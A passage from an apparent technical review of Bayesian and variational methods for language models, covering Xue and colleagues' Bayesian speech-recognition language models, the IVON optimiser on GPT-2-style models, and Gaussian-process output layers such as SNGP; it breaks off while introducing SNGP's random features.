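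Papamarkou and colleagues point out that Laplace and Gaussian variational approximations describe only the region around one good solution, and that their results can change when the same network is written with different parameters. They consider it an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform deep ensembles. For large language models, though, a method that needs less compute than an ensemble could be useful even if it only nearly matched its performance.

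## Speech-recognition experiments against L1, L2 and MAP

The most direct comparison of weight posteriors with L1, L2 and MAP training in language models comes from speech recognition. Xue and colleagues trained recurrent and Transformer language models with each of these penalties and with three kinds of Bayesian layer, then used the models to choose between candidate transcripts. The best Bayesian models had lower perplexity and made slightly fewer word errors. But they used only the mean weights for every prediction, so the experiments barely test averaging over a posterior.

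A speech recogniser uses a language model because different word sequences can sound alike. An acoustic model scores how well each candidate transcript fits the sound, the language model scores how likely the words are as text, and the recogniser picks the candidate with the best combined score. Transcribed conversation is scarce compared with written text, so overfitting is a practical concern.

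### Earlier Bayesian models

Chien and Ku (2014), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, put a Gaussian prior on the weights of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. They trained the network by MAP, so its predictions came from a point estimate. The more Bayesian step was setting the prior's width by maximising the marginal likelihood, $P(D)$ in Bayes' rule. This requires the second derivatives of the loss, which they approximated from a small selection of terms. Chien and Ku (2016), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network for Language Modeling*, again presented the approach as a way to regularise a network with too many parameters.

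Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, objected that MAP prediction "largely loses the benefit of the Bayesian approach". They sampled the posterior with stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which in its simplest form is

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta_t\,g_{t-1}+\sqrt{2\eta_t}\;\xi_t .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the regularised loss on a small batch, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. Without the last term this is ordinary gradient descent. Training on the Penn Treebank, a corpus with 929,000 training words, ran for 40 epochs. Saving the weights every half-epoch after the first four epochs gave 72 networks whose predictions could be averaged. Running all 72 is a heavy computational load for a speech recogniser.

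A group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong looked for a method that needed less computation. Max Lam and colleagues introduced Gaussian-process layers for recurrent language models in 2019. *Comparative Study of Parametric and Representation Uncertainty Modeling for Recurrent Neural Network* (Yu, Lam and colleagues, 2019) compared random weights with random hidden outputs and reported gains over conventional networks in perplexity and word error. *Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Xue, Yu and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to the Transformer, a network whose attention layers let each word draw directly on all earlier ones. The 2022 paper tested these approaches in one set of experiments and added the penalties as baselines.

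### Three kinds of random layer

The recurrent network in the 2022 experiments is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a memory vector $c_t$ and updates it after every word:

$$c_t=f_t\circ c_{t-1}+i_t\circ\tilde c_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=\tanh\!\big(\Theta_c[x_{t-1},h_{t-1},1]\big).$$

The symbol $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new material, the cell input $\tilde c_t$, to add. An output gate controls how much of the memory reaches the hidden state $h_t$, from which the network predicts the next word. The gates and the cell input each have their own weight matrix, such as $\Theta_c$, applied to the previous word's vector $x_{t-1}$ and the previous hidden state.

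Xue and colleagues call a model Bayesian when every entry of a chosen matrix has an independent Gaussian posterior with its own mean and standard deviation. The other matrices remain point estimates. In a Transformer, the chosen matrix is usually the first layer of a feed-forward network, the two-layer network that follows attention in each block.

Their Gaussian-process model also makes the activation function uncertain. Instead of a fixed sigmoid or tanh, a hidden unit computes

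$$f(v)=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\lambda_j\,\phi_j(\Theta v),$$

where the $\phi_j$ are the sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and GELU (a smoothed ReLU). Both the coefficients $\lambda_j$ and the weights $\Theta$ have Gaussian posteriors, and every hidden unit has its own four coefficients. With $\Theta$ fixed, this is a Gaussian process in the weight-space form, but a very restricted one. Suppose each coefficient has an independent standard deviation of 0.1. When a unit's input is 1, the four functions equal 0.73, 0.76, 1 and 0.84, so the output has a standard deviation of 0.17. When the input is 5, they equal 0.99, 1.00, 5 and 5, and the standard deviation is 0.72. The spread depends on how large the activations are, not on whether the training text contained anything similar. The layer therefore lacks the property that makes Gaussian processes attractive, a return to the prior away from the data.

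The variational model keeps the weights deterministic and makes the hidden output random. A small network maps the hidden state to a mean and a variance for a vector $z_t$, which the model uses to predict the next word. A second network produces the prior for $z_t$ in the same way. This noise is specific to each position in the text, so unlike uncertainty about a weight, it need not shrink as the training set grows.

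### A prior centred on a trained network

All three kinds of model maximise an ELBO. For random weights, the penalty term is the KL divergence between two sets of independent Gaussians, which has the closed form

$$\frac12\sum_i\big(d_i^2+r_i^2-1-\log r_i^2\big).$$

For each weight, $d_i$ is the distance between the posterior and prior means, measured in prior standard deviations, and $r_i$ is the posterior standard deviation divided by the prior one. Xue and colleagues set each prior mean to that weight's value in an already trained ordinary network, whereas a standard L2 penalty pulls weights towards zero. They chose the prior variances by experiment, 1 for the LSTM and 0.001 for the Transformer. The MAP baseline uses the same priors.

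The data have already fixed the centre of a prior like this, so it is not a belief held before seeing them. In the one-weight example, with four observations averaging 1.0, maximum likelihood gives 1.0. A prior of variance 1 centred there gives a posterior mean of 1.0 again, with variance 0.2. So in the simplest case the second round of training would not change the prediction. MAP would also leave the weight unchanged, and the same holds for a network whose starting weights exactly minimise the training loss. Any improvement has to come from something else in the procedure, such as the noise added during training or the first run not having reached a minimum.

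The Bayesian models also use a lower initial learning rate than the baselines. In the code that Xue and colleagues released, the Bayesian LSTM continues from a pretrained standard model at an initial rate of 0.1, compared with 5 for the plain LSTM. For the Transformer, the rates are 0.01 and 0.1. They found that starting the remaining weights from random values worked only marginally worse, which is evidence against a simple head start from pretraining as the explanation for the gains. However, those runs still used the trained weights in the prior.

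Each training step used a single sample of the random weights. On AMI, the main test corpus, the LSTM's perplexity was 50.5 with one sample, 50.4 with three and 51.3 with five, while extra samples made the Transformer's perplexity slightly worse. With one sample, the Bayesian layer lengthened training by about 2%, the variational one by 5% and the Gaussian-process one by 10%.

### Results on recorded meetings

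Xue and colleagues trained the language models on 15 million words of transcripts from telephone conversations and AMI, a collection of about 100 hours of recorded meetings. The LSTMs had two layers of 1,024 units, and the Transformers had six blocks. Every model used dropout of 0.2, so the experiment tests only what a posterior adds to dropout.

A recogniser with a 3-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, produced the 20 best candidate transcripts for each utterance, and the neural models rescored them. The metric is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The evaluation set is 8.7 hours long, and the error rates below are averages over three recordings of it, made with headsets, a single distant microphone and an array of distant microphones. Every neural model's predictions, including the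 baseline's, are combined with the 3-gram model's in a weighted average.

| Training method | LSTM perplexity | LSTM word error | Transformer perplexity | Transformer word error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate with dropout | 59.6 | 27.3% | 48.4 | 27.0% |
| L1 | 55.6 | 27.1% | 48.3 | 27.0% |
| L2 | 54.7 | 27.1% | 48.2 | 26.9% |
| MAP | 53.7 | 27.0% | 48.3 | 27.0% |
| Bayesian, all gates or all six feed-forward layers | 53.3 | 27.0% | 51.5 | 27.1% |
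| Bayesian, best placement | 47.1 | 26.7% | 47.3 | 26.8% |
| Gaussian process, best placement | 48.2 | 26.9% | 47.1 | 26.9% |
| Variational, best placement | 53.8 | 27.0% | 49.4 | 27.0% |

For the LSTM, the Bayesian version with the lowest perplexity on the evaluation set cut the NLL by 0.24 per word, of which MAP alone achieved 0.10. MAP also achieved 0.3 of the 0.6-point improvement in word error. In this comparison, at most the remaining 0.3 points can come from having a posterior instead of a penalty with the same prior.

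Rescoring could not lower the word error below 18.9%, the rate obtained by choosing the best candidate in each list of 20. Replacing the 3-gram model with the plain LSTM mixture lowered the error from 29.1% to 27.3%, and the best Bayesian LSTM closed 7% of the remaining gap to 18.9%. Switching from the plain LSTM to the plain Transformer closed about half as much of the gap without any Bayesian method.

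The Transformer gained much less. L1, L2 and MAP left its perplexity within 0.2 of the baseline, which suggests that with dropout it was hardly overfitting, and the best Bayesian placement lowered perplexity by only 1.1. That is not far above the noise in the experiment, since the baseline's perplexity is 48.1 in one table and 48.4 in another. However, Bayesian Transformers trained from three random seeds had similar perplexities of 47.7, 47.5 and 47.4.

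The random seed mattered more for the LSTM. With a posterior on the first layer's cell input, three seeds gave perplexities of 50.5, 51.0 and 53.3, and word error rates of 26.9%, 26.9% and 27.0%. The worst seed did about as well as the MAP model, which had a perplexity of 53.7 and a word error rate of 27.0%. Most of the LSTM improvements were significant at the 5% level, but the tests compare each model with the plain baseline, so they don't show that a Bayesian model makes fewer errors than L1, L2 or MAP. They also don't account for the choice among more than a dozen placements of the posterior.

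### Why only some layers

Xue and colleagues say they made only a few layers random because of the computation required. If a method draws $K$ samples in each of $L$ layers and runs every combination, it needs $K^L$ passes, or 729 for three samples in six layers. But a method can instead draw $K$ complete sets of weights, which takes only $K$ passes, and Xue and colleagues had themselves described the computation as linear in their 2021 paper. With one sample, both methods need a single pass.

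The results give a better reason. In the AMI Transformer, one random feed-forward layer lowered perplexity, but each further layer, added from the bottom upwards, raised it:

| Blocks with a random feed-forward layer | Perplexity | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48.4 | 27.0% |
| 1 | 47.3 | 26.8% |
| 1–2 | 48.0 | 26.9% |
| 1–3 | 48.3 | 26.9% |
| 1–4 | 49.2 | 27.0% |
| 1–5 | 49.6 | 27.0% |
| 1–6 | 51.5 | 27.1% |

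The 2021 experiments on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls, show the same pattern more clearly. Perplexity fell from 41.50 to 40.65 with one random feed-forward layer, but rose to 74.50 with six. Word error on one of the Switchboard test sets fell from 7.9% to 7.7% with one random layer and rose to 8.9% with six.

The width of the prior may explain part of the difference between the two papers. The 2021 Transformer had a prior variance of 1. A feed-forward unit in that model computes a weighted sum of 512 inputs, each of roughly unit size after normalisation, so weights drawn from the prior would give the sum a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{512}\approx 23$. With the later paper's variance of 0.001, it would be about 0.7. The corpora also differ, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

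Xue and colleagues attribute the pattern to the lower layers receiving more varied inputs, which makes their weights more uncertain. As support, they cite a lower ratio of mean to standard deviation in those layers. They may be right, but this doesn't explain the rise from 48.4 to 51.5. Exact inference would give a well-determined weight a narrow posterior, so including it would do little harm. The rise more likely comes from the prior, the independent Gaussians, or the use of the mean weights for prediction.

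To choose the layers automatically, they built a larger network in which each candidate position has two parallel versions, one ordinary and one Bayesian. For the LSTM's cell input, with $v$ for the combined inputs, it computes

$$\tilde c=\alpha\tanh(\Theta_{\text{Bayes}}v)+(1-\alpha)\tanh(\Theta_{\text{point}}v),\qquad \alpha=\frac{e^{a_{\text{Bayes}}}}{e^{a_{\text{Bayes}}}+e^{a_{\text{point}}}} .$$

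Gradient descent learns the two scores $a$ together with the weights, and the lower-scoring version is then dropped. For the LSTM, this search picked the cell inputs of both layers, which gave the 47.1 in the results. For the Bayesian Transformer, its first choice, blocks 1 and 2, gave 48.0, but block 1 alone did better at 47.3. For the Gaussian-process LSTM, the search covered only the three kinds of position that had done best when Xue and colleagues placed the layers by hand. The search is convenient, but these results give no strong reason to trust it over trying a few placements on held-out text.

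### Prediction from the mean weights

After training, Xue and colleagues score every sentence with the weights fixed at their posterior means. They ignore the standard deviations, so the Bayesian model runs as fast as an ordinary one but gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

What the posterior can still do is change where training ends up. Let $L$ be the training loss. For small noise, its average over the sampled weights is approximately

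$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L(\mu+\sigma\epsilon)\big]\approx L(\mu)+\frac12\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_j^2}.$$

The second term penalises curvature, so training favours means in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In the one-weight example the curvature is 4 everywhere, so the noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to the loss whatever the mean is, and the best mean does not change. In a network the curvature varies with the weights, so the noise can shift the best mean. This is regularisation, and it's a reasonable explanation of why a Bayesian LSTM could beat MAP without using its posterior to predict.

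Xue and colleagues list training with weight noise among the methods that lack a full Bayesian framework. But judged by how they predict, their own models are also networks trained with weight noise. They add a useful refinement, which is that training also sets the size of the noise.

Even at the posterior mean, a Gaussian-process layer uses a learned blend of four standard activation functions, so it is more flexible than the baseline, and that flexibility might help on its own. The released code can make the coefficients, the weights, both or neither random, and Xue and colleagues chose both. The published tables include no network with the same blend and point-estimated coefficients, so they can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a more flexible activation function.

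The results also don't show whether calibration improved. The tables report perplexity and word error, but no ECE, reliability curve or comparison with temperature scaling. Perplexity depends partly on calibration, so a fall from 59.6 to 47.1 with little change in word error could mean the baseline was overconfident. It could also reflect better predictions of words that don't affect the choice between 20 similar transcripts. Fitting one temperature to the plain LSTM would have been an easy way to distinguish these explanations.

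Later work on text models mostly does average over several posterior samples, which Samplawski and colleagues describe as the usual way to predict with a Bayesian adapter.

### Mixtures of models

Xue and colleagues obtained their lowest word errors by mixing networks:

$$P=\lambda_1P_{\text{n-gram}}+\lambda_2P_{\text{point}}+(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)P_{\text{Bayes}} .$$

Interpolating separately trained models takes a weighted average of their predictions, as a small ensemble would, rather than averaging over one posterior. Any gain depends on the models making different mistakes, and an ordinary network can contribute to that as well as a Bayesian one can.

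The mixing weights were reportedly chosen to minimise perplexity on the development set, but the reported numbers conflict with this. Adding the plain LSTM to the best Bayesian LSTM raised development perplexity from 46.0 to 47.1. Optimal weights could not have raised it, because they could give the added model a weight of zero. Similarly, the mixture of plain LSTM, plain Transformer and 3-gram has a development perplexity of 54.8, although the Transformer and 3-gram reach 46.9 without the LSTM. Word error is therefore a safer guide than perplexity for the mixtures.

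The second test corpus, LRS2, comes from BBC broadcasts and has only 2.5 million words of training text, a sixth of the AMI total. The test covers clean speech and simulated overlapping speakers, with three separation methods that use several microphones and video of the speaker's lips. Here the first pass used a 4-gram model. Average word error fell from 10.7% for the plain LSTM to 9.4% for the best combination, a relative reduction of 12.1%. However, the best combination used four neural networks alongside the 4-gram, while the plain LSTM result used only one.

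Comparing mixtures with the same number of members gives a smaller figure. Each row after the first adds an LSTM and a Transformer, trained by the method named, to the plain pair:

| Mixture, always with the n-gram | AMI word error | LRS2 word error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM and Transformer | 26.8% | 10.1% |
| plus L1 versions | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| plus L2 versions | 26.6% | 10.0% |
| plus MAP versions | 26.6% | 9.9% |
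| plus Bayesian versions | 26.3% | 9.6% |
| plus Gaussian-process versions | 26.5% | 9.4% |
| plus variational versions | 26.6% | 9.7% |

Of the 1.3-point gain on LRS2, 0.6 points come from adding the plain Transformer to the plain LSTM and 0.2 from adding the MAP versions. Using the Gaussian-process versions instead of the MAP ones gives the remaining 0.5. On AMI, the Bayesian versions beat MAP by 0.3 points. This is the paper's best evidence that Bayesian training improves on a penalty alone, because the systems compared have the same number of networks and the advantage appears on two corpora. The advantage is modest, though, and nobody has ruled out that four plain networks trained from different random seeds would match it.

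Single-model results on LRS2 were less consistent. The Bayesian LSTM chosen by the search had slightly worse perplexity than MAP (65.5 against 65.3) but lower word error (10.4% against 10.6%). The variational LSTM had by far the lowest perplexity, 62.4, and a word error of 10.5%. With one of the three separation methods, the Bayesian models had higher word error than their baselines, at 11.9% against 11.8% for the LSTM and 12.3% against 11.9% for the Transformer. A smaller training set should have made a posterior more useful, but the perplexities of the weight-posterior models show little sign of that.

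### Adapting to a new kind of speech

The 2021 paper by Xue and colleagues reports a more encouraging result from adapting Transformer language models to DementiaBank, a very small corpus of elderly speech with 167,000 words of transcripts. Bayesian adaptation gave a perplexity of 13.99 and a word error rate of 29.88%, compared with 14.56 and 30.25% for ordinary fine-tuning, a significant difference. However, the Bayesian model was already 0.16 points ahead before adaptation, and the comparison includes no L2 or MAP penalty, so a regulariser needing less compute might have done as well.

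Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2025), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation*, applied the idea to LoRA adapters for Whisper, a large multilingual speech recogniser, to adapt it to speech that switches between two languages. They gave every adapter weight an independent Gaussian posterior and a zero-mean prior with a standard deviation of 0.01, and they too predicted with the posterior mean. After training on a Mandarin–English corpus, ordinary LoRA had an error rate of 17.75% on that corpus and the Bayesian adapter 21.19%, compared with 29.4% for the unadapted model. On six separate languages, however, ordinary LoRA raised the average word error rate from 11.06% to 62.8%, while the Bayesian adapter raised it only to 11.19%.

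That is a large practical benefit for anyone who needs the old abilities as well as the new one. Ugan and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, which keeps the adapter close to zero unless the data strongly favour a change. In the Bayesian weight updates, 99.7% of the entries were smaller than 0.001, compared with 4.1% for ordinary LoRA. They suggest that even predicting from the mean can reduce overconfidence, but they measured only error rates. They also did not test an L2 penalty, which pulls an adapter towards zero too.

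## Training a language model from scratch with a weight posterior

Xue and colleagues put a posterior on a few layers and centred its prior on an already trained network. Training from random weights with a posterior on every weight is harder, and nobody had done it for a large language model until 2024, when Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with up to 773 million weights. Their optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), reached slightly lower perplexity than AdamW, the standard optimiser, and took about a fifth more training time. The gain probably doesn't come from averaging over the posterior, because the reported perplexities appear to be computed from the mean weights alone.

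### One step of IVON

Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight by gradient descent on both. IVON instead takes the standard deviation from the curvature of the loss, as the Laplace approximation does, but it keeps re-estimating the curvature during training. Its objective is to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\bar\ell(\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

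where $\theta$ is the weights, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per training example and $p$ is the prior. If $\lambda$ equals the number of examples, this is the negative ELBO. A larger $\lambda$ gives a colder posterior.

For each weight, the optimiser stores a mean $m$, a running average $g$ of the gradient and a running average $h$ of the curvature. Leaving out some technical corrections, one step goes as follows:

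1. Draw a value $\theta=m+\sigma\epsilon$ for every weight, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss on a small batch at the drawn values.
3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h=\hat g\,(\theta-m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Move $g$ a little towards $\hat g$, and $h$ a little towards $\hat h$.
5. Update the mean by $m\leftarrow m-\alpha\,(g+\delta m)/(h+\delta)$. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the weight decay $\delta$ plays the part of a zero-mean Gaussian prior.
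6. Set the new width to $\sigma=1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$.

Step 3 works because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. If the loss curves upwards, the gradient rises when a weight is pushed above its mean and falls when it is pushed below, so the product of push and gradient is positive on average. In the one-weight example with four observations averaging 1.0, the average loss has gradient $\theta-1$ and curvature 1, and the prior corresponds to $\delta=1/4$. At $m=0.8$ and $\sigma^2=0.2$, a draw one standard deviation above the mean gives $\hat h=0.55$, and a draw one below gives 1.45. These average to 1, the true curvature. Step 5 then leaves the mean at 0.8, and step 6 gives a variance of $1/(4\times1.25)=0.2$, so IVON has reached the exact posterior.

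A single estimate can be far off and even negative. For example, a draw 0.2 standard deviations above the mean gives −0.05. A run of such estimates could make $h+\delta$ negative, and then step 6 would have no solution. To keep it positive, the full algorithm adds a small term to the update of $h$. With $x=(1-\beta_2)(\hat h-h)/(h+\delta)$, where $1-\beta_2$ is the fraction by which $h$ moves, the update multiplies $h+\delta$ by $1+x+x^2/2$, which is never less than one half.

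AdamW differs in only a few lines:

| Operation | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Where to compute the gradient | at $m$ | at $m+\sigma\epsilon$ |
| Average of gradients | $g\leftarrow\beta_1g+(1-\beta_1)\hat g$ | the same |
| Average that scales the step | squared gradient, $\hat g^2$ | curvature, $\hat g(\theta-m)/\sigma^2$ |
| Divisor of the step | square root of that average | that average plus $\delta$ |
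| Width of the posterior | none | $1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$ |

IVON and AdamW both run the network forwards and backwards once per step and store three numbers per weight, since IVON can compute $\sigma$ from $h$. IVON also makes a random draw for every weight and does a few extra multiplications. Training a small image classifier took 0.38 hours with either method. It took 0.68 hours with VOGN, an earlier variational optimiser, because VOGN needed a separate squared gradient for every training example.

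The overhead was larger on GPT-2. Learning a weight posterior increased training time from 15.0 to 18.5 hours for the 125-million-weight model and from 37.5 to 44.7 hours for the 355-million-weight model. Shen and colleagues suspect that the sampling step and unoptimised code caused the increase.

### The GPT-2 results

All the models trained for 100,000 steps, without dropout, on 49.2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. IVON drew one set of weights per step.

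| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Reduction in NLL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

A reduction of 0.031 means the model gives the right token about 3% more probability, on geometric average. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the smallest run in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* and got perplexities of 18.0 for IVON and 18.4 for AdamW. The two papers share authors, so this is not an independent replication, but IVON had the lower perplexity both times. The size of the gain is less certain, because AdamW's perplexity differed by 0.3 between the papers, more than the 0.2 gap between the two optimisers in the first paper.

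The tuning also favoured IVON. Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings by a grid search on a smaller model and gave each model size its own learning rate. For AdamW, they took settings from earlier work and list a single learning rate. If that rate was too high for the larger models, it would help explain why IVON's advantage grew with size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and found that many claimed speedups shrank against a well-tuned AdamW. Even the fastest group's speedup fell from 1.4 times at the smallest size to 1.1 times at the largest.

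A gain of this size does not require a posterior. The AdamW settings came from *Sophia* (2023), which introduced a non-Bayesian optimiser that also uses curvature. That optimiser lowered validation loss by 0.04 at 355 million weights and 0.05 at 770 million, somewhat more than IVON did at similar sizes. Lower loss also may not make a model more useful. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) compared three optimisers and found that Sophia had the lowest validation loss but AdamW did best on downstream tests.

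Shen and colleagues do not say explicitly whether the GPT-2 perplexities use the mean weights or an average. They generally use "IVON" to mean an average over 64 samples. However, a separate GPT-2 plot shows that averaging "further improves" perplexity once it uses more than 8 samples, which makes sense only if the starting point is the mean. If so, getting the extra improvement requires running the network at least nine times for every token.

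The width of this posterior also depends on the starting value of the running average $h$, which is chosen by hand. The average keeps 99.999% of its old value at each step, so after 100,000 steps the starting value still has a weight of about 37%, ignoring the small correction term. In a CIFAR-10 test, changing the starting value from 0.5 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 9.9%, which is chance level. The GPT-2 runs used 0.001 with gradient clipping and trained stably, but their standard deviations still partly reflect the chosen starting value as well as what was learned from the text.

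The GPT-2 experiments did not measure calibration, and there may have been little miscalibration to correct. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, recalibrated 45 public pretrained checkpoints and lowered their loss by less than 0.34%, which would be under 0.009 per token for a model with a perplexity of 12.6. If the GPT-2 models were similar, most of the 0.031 gained at 773 million weights came from better predictions rather than better-adjusted confidence.

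### Separating the mean from the average

The image experiments do report both kinds of prediction. The largest used a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD with momentum | 76.63% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.30% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
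| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.46% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

The posterior mean weights alone account for 2.1 of the 2.3 points of accuracy gained over AdamW. They also account for most of the improvement in ECE, but plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) achieves almost as much without a posterior. Compared with SGD, the better baseline here, the mean weights lower ECE by only 0.003, and averaging over the posterior lowers it by a further 0.013. Variational training therefore improves accuracy mainly through the mean weights and calibration mainly through averaging. These results come from vision models, and language models may behave differently.

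Averaging can also hurt calibration. On TinyImageNet, it raised the ECE of a small ResNet-20 from 0.020 at the mean to 0.060. Averaging usually lowers confidence, so it probably made this already well-calibrated network underconfident.

On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced ECE more than averaging samples from the posterior did. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested this missing baseline on the original checkpoints. A single fitted temperature cut the mean network's ECE from 0.035 to 0.013, compared with the 0.022 that Shen and colleagues got from 64 samples. Averaging four samples gave 0.016 and lost 0.3 points of accuracy.

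Their other tests gave mixed results. ViLT, a network that answers questions about pictures, had an ECE of 0.077 after temperature scaling and 0.021 with four samples. On a task of judging statements about pairs of photographs, another network had an ECE of 0.012 after temperature scaling and 0.039 with four samples. Wieczorek and colleagues also developed a way to pass means and variances through the layers in a single run, at two to three times the usual computation. On ImageNet, this method had an NLL of 0.86, lower than both alternatives. They left text generation to future work.

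The closest evidence from text comes from small recurrent classifiers with 2 million weights, which Shen and colleagues also trained with IVON. On IMDB film reviews, averaging lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7% and raised NLL from 0.43 to 0.57. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, it changed almost nothing, with ECE going from 0.017 to 0.014. The mean weights beat AdamW's accuracy on both datasets, so here too the benefit came from training.

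### Random activations instead of random weights

Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, put the randomness in the feed-forward units of a small Transformer and kept the weights as point estimates. Each unit computes a Gaussian from its input, draws a value from it and passes on an activation based on that value. A KL penalty keeps the Gaussian close to a learned prior, and a further penalty keeps the unit from becoming inactive or unstable. Each prediction is the average of several random passes.

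The main comparison used about 19,925 prompt-and-story pairs, a fifth of them for validation, with frozen word embeddings and five epochs of training. The variational model had a lower perplexity than an ordinary Transformer of the same overall design (105.3 against 119.0) but a worse ECE (0.051 against 0.035). In a smaller comparison on 2,000 examples, the variational model did better on both measures, with a perplexity of 198 against 255 and an ECE of 0.044 against 0.060.

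The ordinary model overfitted after the third epoch, when its validation loss began to rise, while the variational model was still improving at the fifth. This looks like the effect of a regulariser, and Ruffenach had no baseline with tuned dropout, weight decay or an ensemble to rule that out. In the larger comparison, the random units in the second and third layers had almost zero KL divergence from their priors, so nearly all the learned randomness was in the first layer.

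Repeated passes changed the model's top choice for a quarter of the tokens, and the mutual information between output and noise was 0.14. Ruffenach calls this a genuine epistemic signal. But the noise does not represent uncertainty about the weights, and neither does the noise in Xue and colleagues' variational model. The experiments also do not test whether the model is wrong more often on tokens with high mutual information.

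### From GPT-2 to current models

The largest published variational pretraining run still seems to be the one from 2024, with 773 million weights. The newest, by Daheim and colleagues, trained a model with 125 million. Their modified IVON lowered perplexity further, from 18.0 to 17.4, but it had to compute many more gradients, and tripling the batch size did about as well for the same computation. Other work applies variational learning to later stages of training. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) used IVON to train adapters, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) used IVON's weight noise to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning.

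As far as outsiders can tell, developers of leading models have not adopted the method. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveyed prominent language models, and every one with a disclosed pretraining optimiser used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, none of which learns a posterior.

The GPT-2 runs show that a factorised Gaussian over every weight of a Transformer can train stably at this size, even with low-precision arithmetic, and match or beat AdamW on perplexity. The theorem that wide factorised networks ignore their data describes a limit that these models evidently had not reached. But GPT-2 is a design from 2019, and these models only continue text. The experiments did not measure confidence in answers after fine-tuning, which changes a model's probabilities considerably.

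A posterior around one trained network may also miss much of the uncertainty from pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then separated. Under their fitted law, models that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent ones. They did not test IVON, but its samples probably disagree even less, because they all come from one Gaussian around the end of a single run.

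The CIFAR-10 results of Shen and colleagues are consistent with this. One IVON posterior had an NLL of 0.219, an ensemble of five ordinary networks had 0.198, and a mixture of five separately trained IVON posteriors had 0.179. For a language model, the mixture would require five pretraining runs.

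## Gaussian-process layers in Transformers

IVON and the Bayesian speech models put their posteriors on weights, whereas a Gaussian process puts the uncertainty on a layer's output. Its predictions should return to the prior away from the training data, although the Gaussian-process activations in the speech models did not do this. Researchers have tried Gaussian processes in a Transformer's output layer and attention layers. In the output layer, they helped BERT, a pretrained text model from 2018, spot requests that fitted none of its categories. In attention layers, they have improved the calibration of small models trained from scratch, though often by little more than dropout does.

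### Distance from the training data

A chatbot trained to answer questions about the weather will still get questions about pizza. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show a flaw in the ordinary output layer, which computes the logit of class $k$ as $h^\top\beta_k$, where $h$ is the network's final vector for the input and $\beta_k$ is the class's weights. Confidence then depends on how far $h$ lies from the boundaries between classes, so a question about pizza can get a very confident label if its vector is far from every boundary.

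Liu and colleagues work out what an ideal model would do. They assume that it predicts well on familiar inputs and knows nothing about unfamiliar ones, where the true label probabilities could be anything. Under NLL and several other proper scoring rules, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is

$$p(y\mid x)=\pi(x)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-\pi(x)\big)\frac1K ,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the input is of a familiar kind and $K$ is the number of classes. If a model with 150 classes gives "weather" a probability of 0.95, but the request has only a 40% chance of being familiar, the ideal confidence is $0.4\times0.95+0.6/150=0.38$.

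Estimating $\pi(x)$ is the hard part. Liu and colleagues propose that uncertainty should rise with an input's distance from the training data. The extended version of their work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance from the data and distance from the class boundary as equally important.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the output layer

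Their method is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process whose kernel falls with distance, $\kappa(h,h')=e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow, so SNGP uses random features:

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b),\qquad \text{logit}_k=\Phi(h)^\top\beta_k .$$

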